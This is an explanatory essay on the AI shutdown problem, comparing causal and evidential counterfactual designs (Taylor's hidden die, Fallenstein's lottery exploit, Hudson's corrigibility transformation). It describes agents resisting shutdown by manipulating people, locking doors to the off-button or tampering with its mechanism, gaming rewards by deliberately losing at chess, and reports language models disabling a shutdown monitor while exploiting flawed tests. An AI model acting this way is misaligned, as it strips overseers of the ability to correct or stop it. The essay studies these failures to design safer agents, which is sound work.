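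A child who knows about the mother's diary from the start can plan to exploit it. Suppose the diary is equally likely to point to either career, and predicts the mother's answer correctly nine times in ten. A child who wants to be a banker can read it and, if it points to banking, ask the mother, and otherwise ask the father. The probability of becoming a banker is then 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.7. A child who would rather be a doctor can do the opposite and lower that probability to 1/2 × 0.1 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.3. So if reading the diary is among the child's possible actions, the career was biased all along. The ghost's diary moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, and the average is 1/2 whatever the child plans to do with it.

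A second question can cause the same problem as a diary. Suppose the child may ask again, and the last answer counts. A child who asks the mother first, and asks the father only if she says "doctor", becomes a banker with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 if the parents answer independently. If the parents always agree, the father gives the same answer as the mother, and the probability stays at 1/2.

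An event that is unbiased but influenceable can therefore easily become biased. When the parents answer independently, the career is unbiased only because BD and DB happen to have the same probability, and most news about either parent would upset that balance. When the parents agree, or a ghost speaks for both, one underlying fact determines both answers, so any news about one answer is equally news about the other, and the balance holds. A designer can test an unbiased event by asking whether it would stay unbiased whatever true information the agent learned. If it would, it is uninfluenceable. An event that fails the test may still be safe in a small, closed setting such as the child's single question, but a capable agent in an open world will find many sources of information, like the diary, that would bias it.

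### Losing at chess on purpose

Even without a diary, an agent may gain by influencing an unbiased event. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss will decide both an agent's side in a chess game and its goal. On heads, the agent plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and its reward is 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without affecting which side it will play.

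If the agent doesn't swap, its goal is a win for white when the coin lands heads. If it swaps, its goal is a win for white when the coin lands tails. The goal is unbiased, because the probability is 1/2 either way. But the agent should swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess than to win one. Suppose its opponent is equally good, so it expects a score of 1/2 if it plays to win. After swapping, it can resign on the first move and score 1, whichever side it has. The designer presumably wanted an agent that tries to win, but gets one that always tries to lose.

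The agent's goal is influenceable for the same reason as the career of a child with independent parents. When the coin lands heads, the agent's goal is a win for white if the agent left the reward functions alone, and the opposite if the agent swapped them. No single value of f for "the coin will land heads" fits both cases.

To see where the extra half point comes from, let X be the event that selects the reward function R1 over R0. The agent's reward is R0 + X · (R1 − R0), and its expected value is

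E[R0] + E[X] · E[R1 − R0] + Cov(X, R1 − R0)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if R1 tends to do better than R0 when R1 is the goal. In an unbiased event, E[X] is the same under every policy, but the covariance may differ. In the chess example, let R1 reward a win for white. An agent that swaps and then resigns lets white win exactly when that is its goal. White wins half the games, so the first term is 1/2, the second is 0, and the covariance adds the other 1/2.

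An honest learner also raises the covariance, as the household robot does when it asks its owner which task to do and then does it. If the event is uninfluenceable, the agent can raise the covariance only by adapting its behavior to the goal in this way. If the event is merely unbiased, the agent may also be able to make the goal match whatever it finds easy, as the chess player does.

The chess player's goal is as fragile as the child's career. If the agent could see the coin before deciding whether to swap, it could choose its goal. For example, it could swap only after tails, so that its goal would always be a win for white.

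### An uninfluenceable equivalent

As the ghost example showed, the child's career is influenceable but has an uninfluenceable counterpart that looks the same to the child. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unbiased learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments and a different prior. Under both processes, each observation has the same probability after every history and action, and the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, is the same after every complete history. Each policy therefore has the same expected reward under both processes, so the same policies are best.

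Their proof constructs the counterpart step by step. It begins with the average reward function before the agent has done anything. For each possible environment, it then adds up the changes in this average that the agent's observations would produce there, including observations that would follow from actions the agent never takes. For the child whose parents answer independently, let R_B be the banker's reward function and R_D the doctor's. The starting average is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes it to R_B, which is a change of 1/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, and hearing "doctor" produces the opposite change. In the world BB both parents would say "banker", so the change is added twice. In BD and DB the two changes cancel. If a banker's career pays 10 and a doctor's pays 1, as in the paper, the results are:

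| World | Reward function in the uninfluenceable counterpart | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" is in BB or BD with equal probability and expects a reward of (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10, as before. A child who hears "doctor" from her is in DB or DD and expects (5.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1. The father's unspoken answer also affects these rewards, but its effects average to zero because an unbiased process has no predictable changes.

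The weights 3/2 and −1/2 work for reward functions, because 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D is just another way of scoring histories, in which medicine counts slightly against the child. They don't work for events, because "Banking is the right career" would need a probability of 3/2 in the world BB and −1/2 in DD, and probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. The proof by contradiction already showed that no valid probabilities would work with this prior.

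To find an uninfluenceable counterpart for an event, we have to change the prior over worlds instead, as the ghost does. This also works in general. Let the ghost decide at the outset whether the unbiased event X will happen, with probability X(h₀), where h₀ is the empty history. Whenever the agent has reached history h and takes action a, the ghost then picks the observation o with probability

P(o | h, a) · X(hao) / X(h) if it decided that X will happen, and

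P(o | h, a) · (1 − X(hao)) / (1 − X(h)) if it decided that X will not.

Each set of probabilities adds up to 1 because X satisfies the step-by-step averaging condition that defines an unbiased event. For an agent that doesn't know what the ghost decided, every observation keeps its old probability. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that the ghost decided in favour of X is X(h) after every history h. For the child, X starts at X(h₀) = 1/2 and rises to 1 on hearing "banker", so a ghost that favours banking says "banker" with probability 1/2 × 1 / (1/2) = 1, as in the story.

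In the chess example, the recipe adds a ghost that fixes the agent's goal in advance and then controls the coin. If the ghost has chosen a win for white, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails when it swaps them. The swap therefore changes which side the agent plays but not its goal. The agent's observations and rewards have the same probabilities as before, so its best policy is still to swap and then resign. An agent that cannot influence its goal can thus behave just as badly as one that does. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the agent's overall reward function whether the learning process behind it is biased, so they assess the process itself rather than the resulting behaviour.

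## Why the causal counterfactual's event is unbiased and uninfluenceable

An agent whose goal depends on whether a human presses a button can usually bias that event. To avoid this, the researcher Jessica Taylor described an agent that still responds to the button, but whose goal refers to a hidden die that it can neither load nor replace. The die turns the causal reading of "if the human presses the button" into a goal for an agent in a world with a real button. This removes the agent's motive to interfere with the button, but it also makes the agent act as if the button had no connection with what the human wants.

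### A die behind the button

As before, the agent should pursue Ua if the button stays up at time t and Ub if it goes down. Suppose that a three-sided die, which the agent cannot see, controls a mechanism attached to the button. With a small probability ε the die comes up a, and the mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it comes up b, and the mechanism pulls the button down even if nobody touches it. Otherwise the die comes up blank and the button works normally. The agent's utility is

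U = q · [die = a] · Ua + (1 − q) · [die = b] · Ub

where a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is the same fixed weight as before. When the die comes up blank, U is 0 whatever the agent does.

We can rewrite this goal with Pearl's "do". The second term has the expected value (1 − q) · P(die = b) · E[Ub | die = b]. Nothing else in the world affects the die, and the die affects nothing except the button. The news that it came up b is therefore evidence of the button's position and its effects, and of nothing else. Conditioning on b gives the same result as intervening to press the button, just as conditioning on the random motor gave the same result as pushing the barometer's needle. The same holds for a, so

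E[U] = ε · ( q · E[Ua | do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[Ub | do(press)] )

The factor ε multiplies everything and makes no difference to which policy is best.

An agent with this goal obeys real presses, even though its utility ignores nearly all of them, because it sees the button but not the die. If the button is down, the die cannot have come up a, so the first term is 0. The agent can score only if the die came up b, in which case Ub counts, so it pursues Ub. A human's press looks the same to the agent, so it responds the same way. If the button stays up, the agent pursues Ua by the same reasoning.

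Before time t, the agent prepares for both cases, in proportions that depend on q. With q = 1/2, Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen the button. With q close to 1, it prepares almost entirely for Ua, much as it would under utility indifference, an older method that compensates an agent for the utility it loses when its goal changes. Carey and Everitt explain in *Human Control* (2023) that an agent using utility indifference plans as though no shutdown instruction could arrive, and may therefore build helper agents that cannot be shut down. An agent that gives real weight to both cases has a reason to keep its helpers responsive to the button.

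### Persuading the human

Suppose the die presses the button in 1% of cases and blocks it in 1%, and the human tries to press it with probability p. The button then goes down with probability 0.01 + 0.98p, which is 0.5 when p is 0.5. If the agent persuades the human, raising p to 0.9, the probability becomes 0.892. The agent can therefore bias the position of the button. But the event in its goal is "the die came up b", which has probability 0.01 whether or not the agent persuades anyone.

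The event also passes the one-step averaging test:

| | Human presses with probability 0.5 | Human presses with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the button goes down | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Probability of b if the button is down | 0.02 | 0.0112 |
| Probability of b if the button is up | 0 | 0 |
| Average probability of b | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After the persuasion, more of the presses are ordinary ones, so a lowered button is weaker evidence that the die came up b. But the button also goes down more often, and the two effects cancel.

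The event is uninfluenceable too. If we make the roll part of the initial state, like the coin toss in the envelope, f(s) is 1 for the initial states in which the die came up b and 0 for the others. The agent can learn something about the result by watching the button, but it cannot change the result by persuading the human, jamming the button or leaving the press to a coin.

The causal counterfactual removes the agent's motive to persuade the human. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility if it ends up pursuing Ub and 2 if it ends up pursuing Ua. If its goal depended on the real button, it would expect 6 by leaving the human alone and 0.892 × 10 + 0.108 × 2, or about 9.14, by persuading the human to press. With the die and q = 1/2, it expects 0.01 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 10) = 0.06 whether or not it persuades the human, so it does better not to if persuasion takes any effort.

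The human is as easy to persuade as before, but the agent gains nothing by persuading them and has no reason to avoid it. If a useful action happened to lead the human to press the button, or not to press it, the agent would not count that against the action. The agent also has no reason to help the human decide well, and Carey and Everitt criticise the causal method for not encouraging the agent to inform the human properly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether indifference is the right aim. It drops the usual requirement that an agent should not try to cause a request to shut it down, because encouraging such a request might be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

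This assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the die. If it could, it would have a strong reason to do so, because making a and b each come up half the time would raise its expected utility from 0.06 to 3. Armstrong's version uses a quantum event, which no agent can bias, but something still has to connect that event to the button, and a capable agent might tamper with that connection.

### What the substitute events must satisfy

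Armstrong and O'Rourke give general conditions for a causal counterfactual. Let X be an event that the agent may be able to bias, and suppose that the designer wants the agent to pursue the reward function R1 if X happens and R0 if it does not. The designer finds two unbiased events, Y1 and Y0, to stand in for "X happens" and "X does not happen", and gives the agent the reward

R = Y1 · R1 + Y0 · R0

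where each event's symbol also stands for its indicator. In Taylor's example, X is "the button goes down", Y1 is "the die came up b" and Y0 is "the die came up a". After every history, three conditions must hold:

1. The probability of Y1 is no greater than the lowest probability of X that any policy could bring about. The probability of Y0 is likewise no greater than the lowest probability of "not X".
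2. Y1 is independent of R1, and Y0 is independent of R0.
3. The probabilities of Y1 and Y0 are not both zero.

The die meets the first condition because even an agent with complete control over the human cannot push the probability of a lowered button below 0.01 or above 0.99. Once the agent has seen that the button is up, the lowest probability of X is 0, so the condition requires Y1 to have probability 0 too, which it does. If the agent could clamp the button so that the mechanism could not move it, the condition would fail. A raised button would no longer rule out b, and the agent might keep pursuing Ub with the button up.

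The third condition is why the die has to be hidden. If the agent found out that the die had come up blank, every policy would give it a reward of 0, so it would have no reason to obey the button or do anything else.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use the second condition to prove that the agent obeys. Suppose X is now certain to happen. By the first condition, Y0 has probability 0, so the agent's expected reward is the expected value of Y1 · R1. If Y1 and R1 are independent, this equals the probability of Y1 multiplied by the expected value of R1. The probability of Y1 is above zero and the same for every policy, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by following whichever policy is best for R1, as the designer wanted. If Y1 and R1 are not independent, the expected value cannot be split this way. The agent then cares about how well R1 turns out in the cases where Y1 happened, which may be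 unusual. Taylor's two objections to her own construction both arise this way.

### Random checks at the door

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the human's random checks on one customer in a hundred can replace the die. After a check, the customer wears a wristband if and only if they are old enough to drink, whatever the robot did. The repair sets Y0 to "a human checked this customer, who was old enough" and Y1 to "a human checked this customer, who was too young". The robot gains a point for a drink served in the first case and loses one for a drink served in the second. Drinks served to anyone else don't affect its score. The penalties at the door stay the same.

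At the bar, the robot usually cannot tell whether a human checked the customer, because a check that finds no mistake leaves no trace. But a customer with a wristband was either unchecked or found to be old enough, so the robot can only gain by serving them. A customer without a wristband was either unchecked or found to be too young, so the robot can only lose by serving them. The robot therefore serves only customers with wristbands, as it did under the original reward.

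The difference is in what the robot does at the door. One customer in 200 is both old enough and checked by a human, so the robot can expect 1/200 of a point per customer at the bar. It cannot raise this figure by handing out wristbands, because the checks would correct them in every case that counts:

| Policy at the door | Expected penalty | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
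| Follow the customer's looks | 1/300 | 1/200 | 1/600 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1/200 | 1/200 | 0 |
| Give no one a wristband | 1/200 | 1/200 | 0 |

The robot now does best by judging each customer's age as well as it can, but it still has no reason to ask for identification. The repair makes the robot honest but no better informed, and about a third of the customers it serves are still too young.

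### Ignoring a case and disbelieving it

Taylor's agent does not care what happens when the die comes up blank. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent behaves exactly like one that believes the die cannot come up blank. They call this "effective disbelief".

Their example is a coin flip. One agent is certain that the coin will land tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds. Another agent has accurate beliefs but gets a fixed reward if the coin lands heads. It will also bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

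In general, let Z be an unbiased event, and compare an agent that maximises R while disbelieving in Z with an agent that has accurate beliefs and the reward

R′ = Z · c + (1 − Z) · R

where c is a constant. The second agent's expected reward after a history h is

P(Z | h) · c + (1 − P(Z | h)) · E[R | h, not Z]

The expectation at the end of the formula is what the first agent maximises. Because Z is unbiased, P(Z | h) does not depend on the policy, so the rest of the formula only multiplies this expectation by a positive constant and adds another constant. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order. The proof requires Z to be unbiased, because otherwise the second agent could also gain by making Z more or less likely.

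A designer may want this effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a concert robot that gets its whole reward, including penalties, only when a human checks the customer. It behaves as if a human will check everybody. With the original penalties, this doesn't change what it does at the door. But suppose the penalty for asking for identification were a quarter of a point instead of a whole point. A robot that acts as if every mistake will be caught would expect to lose a third of a point by judging a customer by appearance, so it would ask everyone for identification. The robot with the causal repair in the table, which still weights its penalties by their true probabilities, would expect to lose only 1/300 of a point, so it would keep judging by appearance.

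In Taylor's construction, Z is "the die comes up blank" and c is 0. The agent may know that the die comes up blank 98% of the time, but it acts as if the die always either blocks the button or presses it. It therefore acts as if the human's hand has no effect on the button.

### Bets on a broken button

Suppose that the human is as likely as not to try to press the button. With q = 1/2, the agent gives equal weight to the die's two remaining results, and neither depends on what the human intends:

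| | True probability | Weight in the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human tries, button goes down | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Human tries, button stays up | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Human does not try, button goes down | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Human does not try, button stays up | 0.495 | 0.25 |

The human tries and fails only if the die comes up a, so the true probability of this case is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The agent weights it fifty times too heavily.

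Taylor points out that a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs could exploit this. Suppose the other agent offers a ticket that pays 10 if the human tries to press the button and the button stays up. The ticket is worth 0.05. If resources are equally useful for both goals, Taylor's agent will pay up to 2.5. At a price of 2, it loses an average of 1.95 per ticket.

The agent can buy the ticket even if it has the probabilities right. Its utility is 0 in the 98% of cases in which the die comes up blank, so paying for the ticket doesn't reduce its utility there. In the other 2%, it gains 0.5 on average. This can happen without a bookmaker, because any decision that pays off only if the button fails is a bet of this kind, such as buying an expensive insurance policy against a faulty button.

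Making the die interfere less often would not help, because the agent gives "tried and failed" a weight of 0.25 however small ε is, while the true probability is ε/2. If the die interfered with the button in one case in 10,000 each way, the agent would overweight a failed attempt by a factor of 5,000. Making the die interfere more often would bring the weights closer to the truth, but it would also overrule the human more often. The weights become accurate when ε reaches 1/2, at which point the die never comes up blank and the human has no control over the button.

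Changing only an agent's utility function, and leaving its beliefs alone, does not prevent bad bets. The theorem on effective disbelief shows that the agent makes the same bets as it would if it acted on false beliefs. Taylor's agent, for example, has accurate beliefs and still buys the ticket. A reader distinguishes the two approaches in the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 post that also uses a causal counterfactual. The reader objects to designs in which an agent acts on false beliefs, and contrasts them with earlier work that put the effect into the utility function.

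### People who do not give up

Taylor credits her second objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky. If people push the button and it does not go down, they will presumably try to stop the agent in some other way, such as with bombs. This would make it harder for the agent to achieve Ua, so the agent has a reason to prevent this reaction in advance, for instance by manipulating people psychologically.

Any agent might have some reason to manipulate people, but the die makes that reason much stronger. Suppose that the agent can expect 10 units of Ua if people leave it in peace and 2 if they attack it, that they attack whenever they try the button and it stays up, and that the agent would lose 1 unit under either goal by manipulating them. An agent that used the true probability of this case, 0.005, would expect to gain only 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 by preventing an attack, so it wouldn't manipulate them. Taylor's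 agent gives the same case a weight of 0.25 and expects to gain 0.25 × 8 = 2, so it does.

The button could also go down when nobody wanted it to. People will probably then try to restart the agent, and if Ub rewards staying shut down, the agent has a reason to prevent the restart too.

The die remains unbiased and uninfluenceable because the agent's manipulation changes what people do if the die comes up a, without changing how likely it is to come up a. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second condition, however, rules this case out. Among cases where the button stays up, people attack only when the die came up a, so Ua tends to be lower in those cases and is not independent of Y0. The betting ticket breaks the same condition because it pays out only if the die came up a. The proof that the agent will simply do its best by R0 or R1 therefore does not apply to an agent that can place such bets or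 that has to deal with people who resist.

In principle, the designer could restore independence by telling people to do nothing if the button fails. Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. It would also require people to let an agent they wanted to stop keep running when the button had failed because of an ordinary fault.

### Intervening on the wish instead

Both objections arise because the die comes between the human's attempt and the button. *Stop button* proposes intervening earlier, on the human's decision. The agent evaluates its ordinary goal supposing that the human does not want to press the button. If the human is about to press it, the agent supposes that they change their mind. The human in this supposed world never pushes a button that fails to move, so they don't reach for a bomb.

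However, the agent now acts as if what people want did not depend on its behavior. A commenter on *Stop button* imagines an agent that openly prepares to kill everyone. The people watching it want to shut it down, but it locks the doors that lead to the button. It does this because its goal refers only to wishes that come from an intervention, and their wish has ordinary causes.

Taylor's agent cannot ignore a real press in this way because it cannot tell a real press from one caused by the die. To give a wish the same protection, a designer would need a mechanism that occasionally changed what a person wanted without leaving a trace. Few people would agree to be connected to such a mechanism, and it would be much harder to build than a motor behind a button.

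Carey and Everitt's formal version, which they call "causal indifference", also intervenes on the human's instruction. The agent maximises its expected normal utility, supposing that an intervention prevents a shutdown request, plus its expected shutdown utility, supposing that an intervention produces one. The shutdown utility imposes a penalty of k if the agent fails to shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that, for some k, the agent shuts down whenever the human requests it, the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and shutting it down does no harm on balance. But they assume that some policy obeys every request, and that the best policies have the last two properties whenever k is large enough. These are strong assumptions about an agent that has no incentive to keep the human informed, and Carey and Everitt report an example in which the method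 fails.

### Two subagents and a refusal

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into two subagents. One maximises the ordinary goal supposing do(button unpressed), and the other maximises the shutdown goal supposing do(button pressed). They must agree on every action, or the agent takes a default one, such as doing nothing. Neither subagent has a reason to manipulate the button, since each supposes the button is already in the position it wants. Each also wants the button's signal to be accurate, because it expects an accurate signal to favour it.

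Readers soon raised the problem of bad bets again. Someone in the discussion suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs, which would correct the agent's probabilities by trading on its internal betting market, but had no argument either way on whether this subagent would start to influence the button. The division doesn't seem to deal with resistance either. The first subagent still expects people to find that the button doesn't work, so it has a reason to pacify them. The second could veto this, but it supposes that the button is down and so has nothing at stake.

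Shutdown proposals from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used other approaches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several separate utilities in a strict order, after proving that no single reward function can meet all the usual criteria in every environment of a certain class. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests making shutdown the agent's primary goal, with useful work as a secondary goal for when it fails to get shut down. Neither proposal relies on the agent supposing that the button is in a different position from its actual one.

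The recent method most similar to Taylor's is in Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). Hudson lets the agent refuse a shutdown or any other change to its goal without penalty. Each action then earns the reward the agent would expect from that action if it refused all such changes, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. The supposition is now about the agent's own refusal, and the method needs no rare event.

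For example, suppose an agent can reach a target worth 10 by a direct path, but a tile on the path triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent could first take a detour, which lowers its reward by 1, to push a button that disables these requests. Under its original goal, the direct path is worth 10 if it refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. If it could not refuse, it would take the detour. Under Hudson's goal, taking the direct path and accepting shutdown earns 10 + δ, while the detour earns at most 9 + δ, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

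Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models could pass their coding tasks only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When Hudson told the models simply to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases on average. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%. They still tried to exploit the tests about as often, but almost never tried to hide it.

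These results concern whether a system accepts shutdown, which is separate from how well it bets. Hudson's formula appears to leave the betting problem unsolved. Suppose the agent on the direct path is offered a ticket that costs 8 and pays 10 if it reaches the target. The agent values the ticket as though it will refuse to shut down, so it expects to collect the full 10. In fact it accepts shutdown half the time, so the ticket is worth 5 and the agent loses 3 on average if it buys. In Taylor's construction, the agent gives too much weight to a press that fails, and here it evaluates the ticket as if every request failed. Hudson's guarantee that the transformation does not reduce performance does not rule out this loss, because it covers rewards only up to the first request.

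Whether the agent has a reason to disable the requests depends on whether people punish it for refusing them. Suppose people respond to a refusal with force, which reduces the value of the target from 10 to 4. If disabling the requests also prevents this confrontation, the detour is worth 9, while the direct path with refusal is worth 7 on average. Since Hudson's rewards are based on the value of refusing, the agent would again do best by disabling the requests. A designer could avoid this by ensuring that nobody punishes a refusal in the situations from which the agent learns these values, but that comes close to Taylor's idea of telling people to do nothing when the button fails.

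## Why the evidential counterfactual's event is biased and influenceable

Taylor traced both faults of her die to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* she suggests that a method without a causal counterfactual would be better, but she is unsure whether one exists. The evidential counterfactual is an obvious candidate. It needs no die, because the agent's goal refers to a person actually pressing the button. But the agent can persuade that person, jam the button or press it itself, so it can both bias and influence that event.

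### A goal that refers to the real press

If we replace each "do" in Taylor's formula with ordinary conditioning and set q to 1/2, a policy π has the value

V(π) = 1/2 · E[Ua | no press, π] + 1/2 · E[Ub | press, π]

This is a reconstruction, since Taylor writes out only the causal formula. To see what the agent does with it, we can write each conditional expectation as a sum over complete histories. Conditioning on a press discards the histories without one and divides the probabilities of the rest by P(press | π). Each history with a press therefore counts 1/2 ÷ P(press | π) times as much as its true probability warrants, and each history without a press counts 1/2 ÷ P(no press | π) times as much:

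| Probability of a press | Factor for histories with a press | Factor for histories without |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 1/1,000 | 500 | 0.5005 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.5000005 |

If the human presses the button half the time, both factors are 1 and the agent weighs every history correctly, so it avoids the previous design's bad bets. Taylor's agent would pay up to 2.5 for the ticket on a failed press, which is worth 0.05, but the evidential agent will pay only 0.05. It also doesn't overweight the case where people find that the button doesn't work, because it gives that case its true probability of 0.005.

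The fix depends on the first row of the table. Suppose the human presses the button only one day in ten, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 10 if the human presses it. The ticket is worth 1, but the agent will pay up to 5 because it counts each press five times. A designer could avoid this by setting the weights to the actual probabilities of a press and no press. But then the agent would be maximising its expected utility, and it would go back to jamming the button whenever it expects more utility from Ua.

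The fixed weights remove the agent's motive to make presses more common in general. The agent in the earlier example expects 10 from Ub and 2 from Ua, and can raise the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 by persuading the human. If the persuasion changes nothing else, V is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 10 = 6 before and after. The agent can still gain by choosing which histories contain presses.

### Winning the lottery by arranging a press

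The researcher Benja Fallenstein found the best-known way to exploit this. For example, suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Its utility is 100 if the ticket wins and 10 if it loses, whichever of the two goals it ends up pursuing. The agent builds a device that guards the button. If the ticket wins, the device presses the button, and if the ticket loses, it blocks any press.

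Given that there was a press, the ticket certainly won, so E[Ub | press] is 100. Given that there was no press, the ticket lost, so E[Ua | no press] is 10. The agent therefore values its plan at 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 100 = 55. The agent's true expected utility is 10.00009, the same as it would be without the device.

| | Human decides about the button | Device ties the press to the ticket |
|---|---|---|
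| True expected utility | 10.00009 | 10.00009 |
| Causal goal | 10.00009 | 10.00009 |
| Evidential goal | 10.00009 | 55 |

The causal goal doesn't reward building the device, because moving the button from outside has no effect on a lottery draw. The evidential agent will give up almost 45 units of utility to build it. It would value the plan at 55 even if the odds were one in a trillion, since conditioning on a press removes the odds from the calculation. For the same reason, it would prefer a prize ten times as large and a billion times less likely.

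This requires the agent to bias the press a great deal. Suppose the human could get past the device and press the button on one day in a hundred, whatever the agent did. Nearly all presses would then be the human's, a press would raise the ticket's chance of having won only to about one in ten thousand, and the plan would be worth about 10.0045. If the agent had to keep the probability of a press at exactly 1/2, both factors in the earlier table would be 1, and the agent would gain nothing from the device.

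In Fallenstein's own version, the device presses the button unless the ticket wins. With equal payoffs for the two goals, this is also worth 55, so the evidential agent is indifferent between making a press almost certain and making it almost impossible. But if Ub rewards only staying shut down, lottery winnings are useless after a press, so only Fallenstein's arrangement benefits the agent. The agent then spends its money on a ticket and gets shut down in 999,999 cases out of a million.

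Fallenstein was examining utility indifference. In one form of it, an agent that ends up with no press scores by its ordinary goal u. After a press it also gets compensation, so it scores

v − E[v | press] + E[u | no press]

where v is the shutdown goal. The first two terms cancel on average, so the agent expects E[u | no press] in either case. That is the evidential goal with all the weight on the first half. In the lottery example, suppose that v is worth 5 after a press. When the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent gets 5 − 5 + 100 = 100, as compensation for a jackpot that it never won. It therefore values the plan at 100. Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this is an "infinite improbability drive".

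The same attitude would be absurd in a person. Imagine someone who has been made indifferent, in this way, to whether anyone tries to kill him before midnight. He instructs a machine to play a lottery at eleven o'clock, to kill him if it loses, and to send him the winnings at one in the morning if it wins. He values the evening as though he had already won, because he judges it by the cases in which nobody tries to kill him.

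### Two ways of closing the lottery

Fallenstein also considered a version closer to Armstrong's original proposal, in which a wire carries the signal from the button and occasionally fails. When the signal gets through after a press, the compensation is based on what the agent would expect after a press whose signal fails. The lottery trick still works if the agent controls both the button and the wire. The agent always presses the button and lets the signal fail only if the ticket wins, so the compensation is again the value of a jackpot.

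If the wire fails purely by chance, conditioning on a failure doesn't make the ticket more likely to win. Fallenstein saw no way to rebuild the trick in this case, but wasn't sure it could be proved impossible. The agent would still make bad bets, because it would act as though the signal never got through. Like the die, the chance failure stops the lottery trick only as long as the agent can't influence the failure.

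Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the idea of compensation but calculate it differently. Suppose the designer will change the agent's reward function from R to R′ just after time t. At that point the agent receives an extra reward of

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h)

where h is the history it has actually reached, V*(R, h) is the most it could have expected from there under the old reward function, and V(R′, h) is what it expects from its own policy under the new one. After a losing ticket, with the figures above, C is 10 − 5 = 5, which brings the total to 10. The agent gets 100 only if the ticket really won. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent does its best by R up to time t and by R′ afterwards. At the concert, a change of reward between the door and the bar would make the robot hand out wristbands honestly, since the correction cancels anything it could gain by selling more drinks later.

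The two methods calculate the compensation from different histories. Fallenstein's formula averages over all the histories without a press, which the agent can arrange to be the lucky ones, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction uses only the history the agent is in. They acknowledge that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no incentive to keep it. Reducing the second term slightly, to (1 − ε) · V(R′, h) for some small ε, would make the correction more stable.

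### A coin that decides what to press for

The lottery requires an extreme change in the probability of a press. A second illustration shows that an agent can also exploit the evidential goal without changing that probability.

Suppose the household robot's owner can press a button before lunch. The robot should cook (Ub) if the owner presses it and tidy (Ua) otherwise. A fair coin at the warehouse decides whether the morning's delivery brings groceries or cleaning supplies. If it brings groceries, cooking is worth 20 and tidying 10. If it brings cleaning supplies, tidying is worth 20 and cooking 10. The owner doesn't know about the delivery and is equally likely to want either task.

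If the robot leaves the button to the owner, a press is independent of the delivery. Each conditional expectation is 1/2 × 20 + 1/2 × 10 = 15, and so is V. If the robot instead takes over the button and presses it exactly when groceries arrive, a press implies groceries and no press implies cleaning supplies. Both expectations and V then rise to 20, although the probability of a press is still 1/2.

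The causal goal stays at 15 in both cases, because setting the button from outside would not change the delivery. Under the evidential goal, the robot gains 5 units by taking the decision away from its owner. It can get itself given whichever goal is easier, as the chess player did when it swapped its reward functions and resigned.

The owner is worse off, as she was when the robot tossed a coin to set her switch. If the wrong task is worth nothing to her, her average falls from 15 to 10, because she gets the task she wanted only half the time, and it is worth 20 when she does. On a quarter of days the button goes down although she wanted the house tidied, and on another quarter it stays up although she wanted lunch. Together these errors leave the overall probability of a press unchanged, but each gives her the wrong task. The button is there to let her choose, and a robot that causes as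 many unwanted presses as it prevents wanted ones takes that choice away as surely as one that jams the button.

### Acting on signs of a coming press

In the delivery example, the robot creates a link between the coin and the press. If such a link already exists, we may well want the agent to use it, but the causal goal prevents this.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a related causal method, which the post credits to Chris Olah. In the discussion, a reader proposes a test in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. The agent scores α for a paperclip if the button goes down, β for a staple if it stays up, and nothing otherwise. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails.

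With α = 3 and β = 2, the two kinds of goal value the agent's policies as follows:

| Policy | Causal value | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

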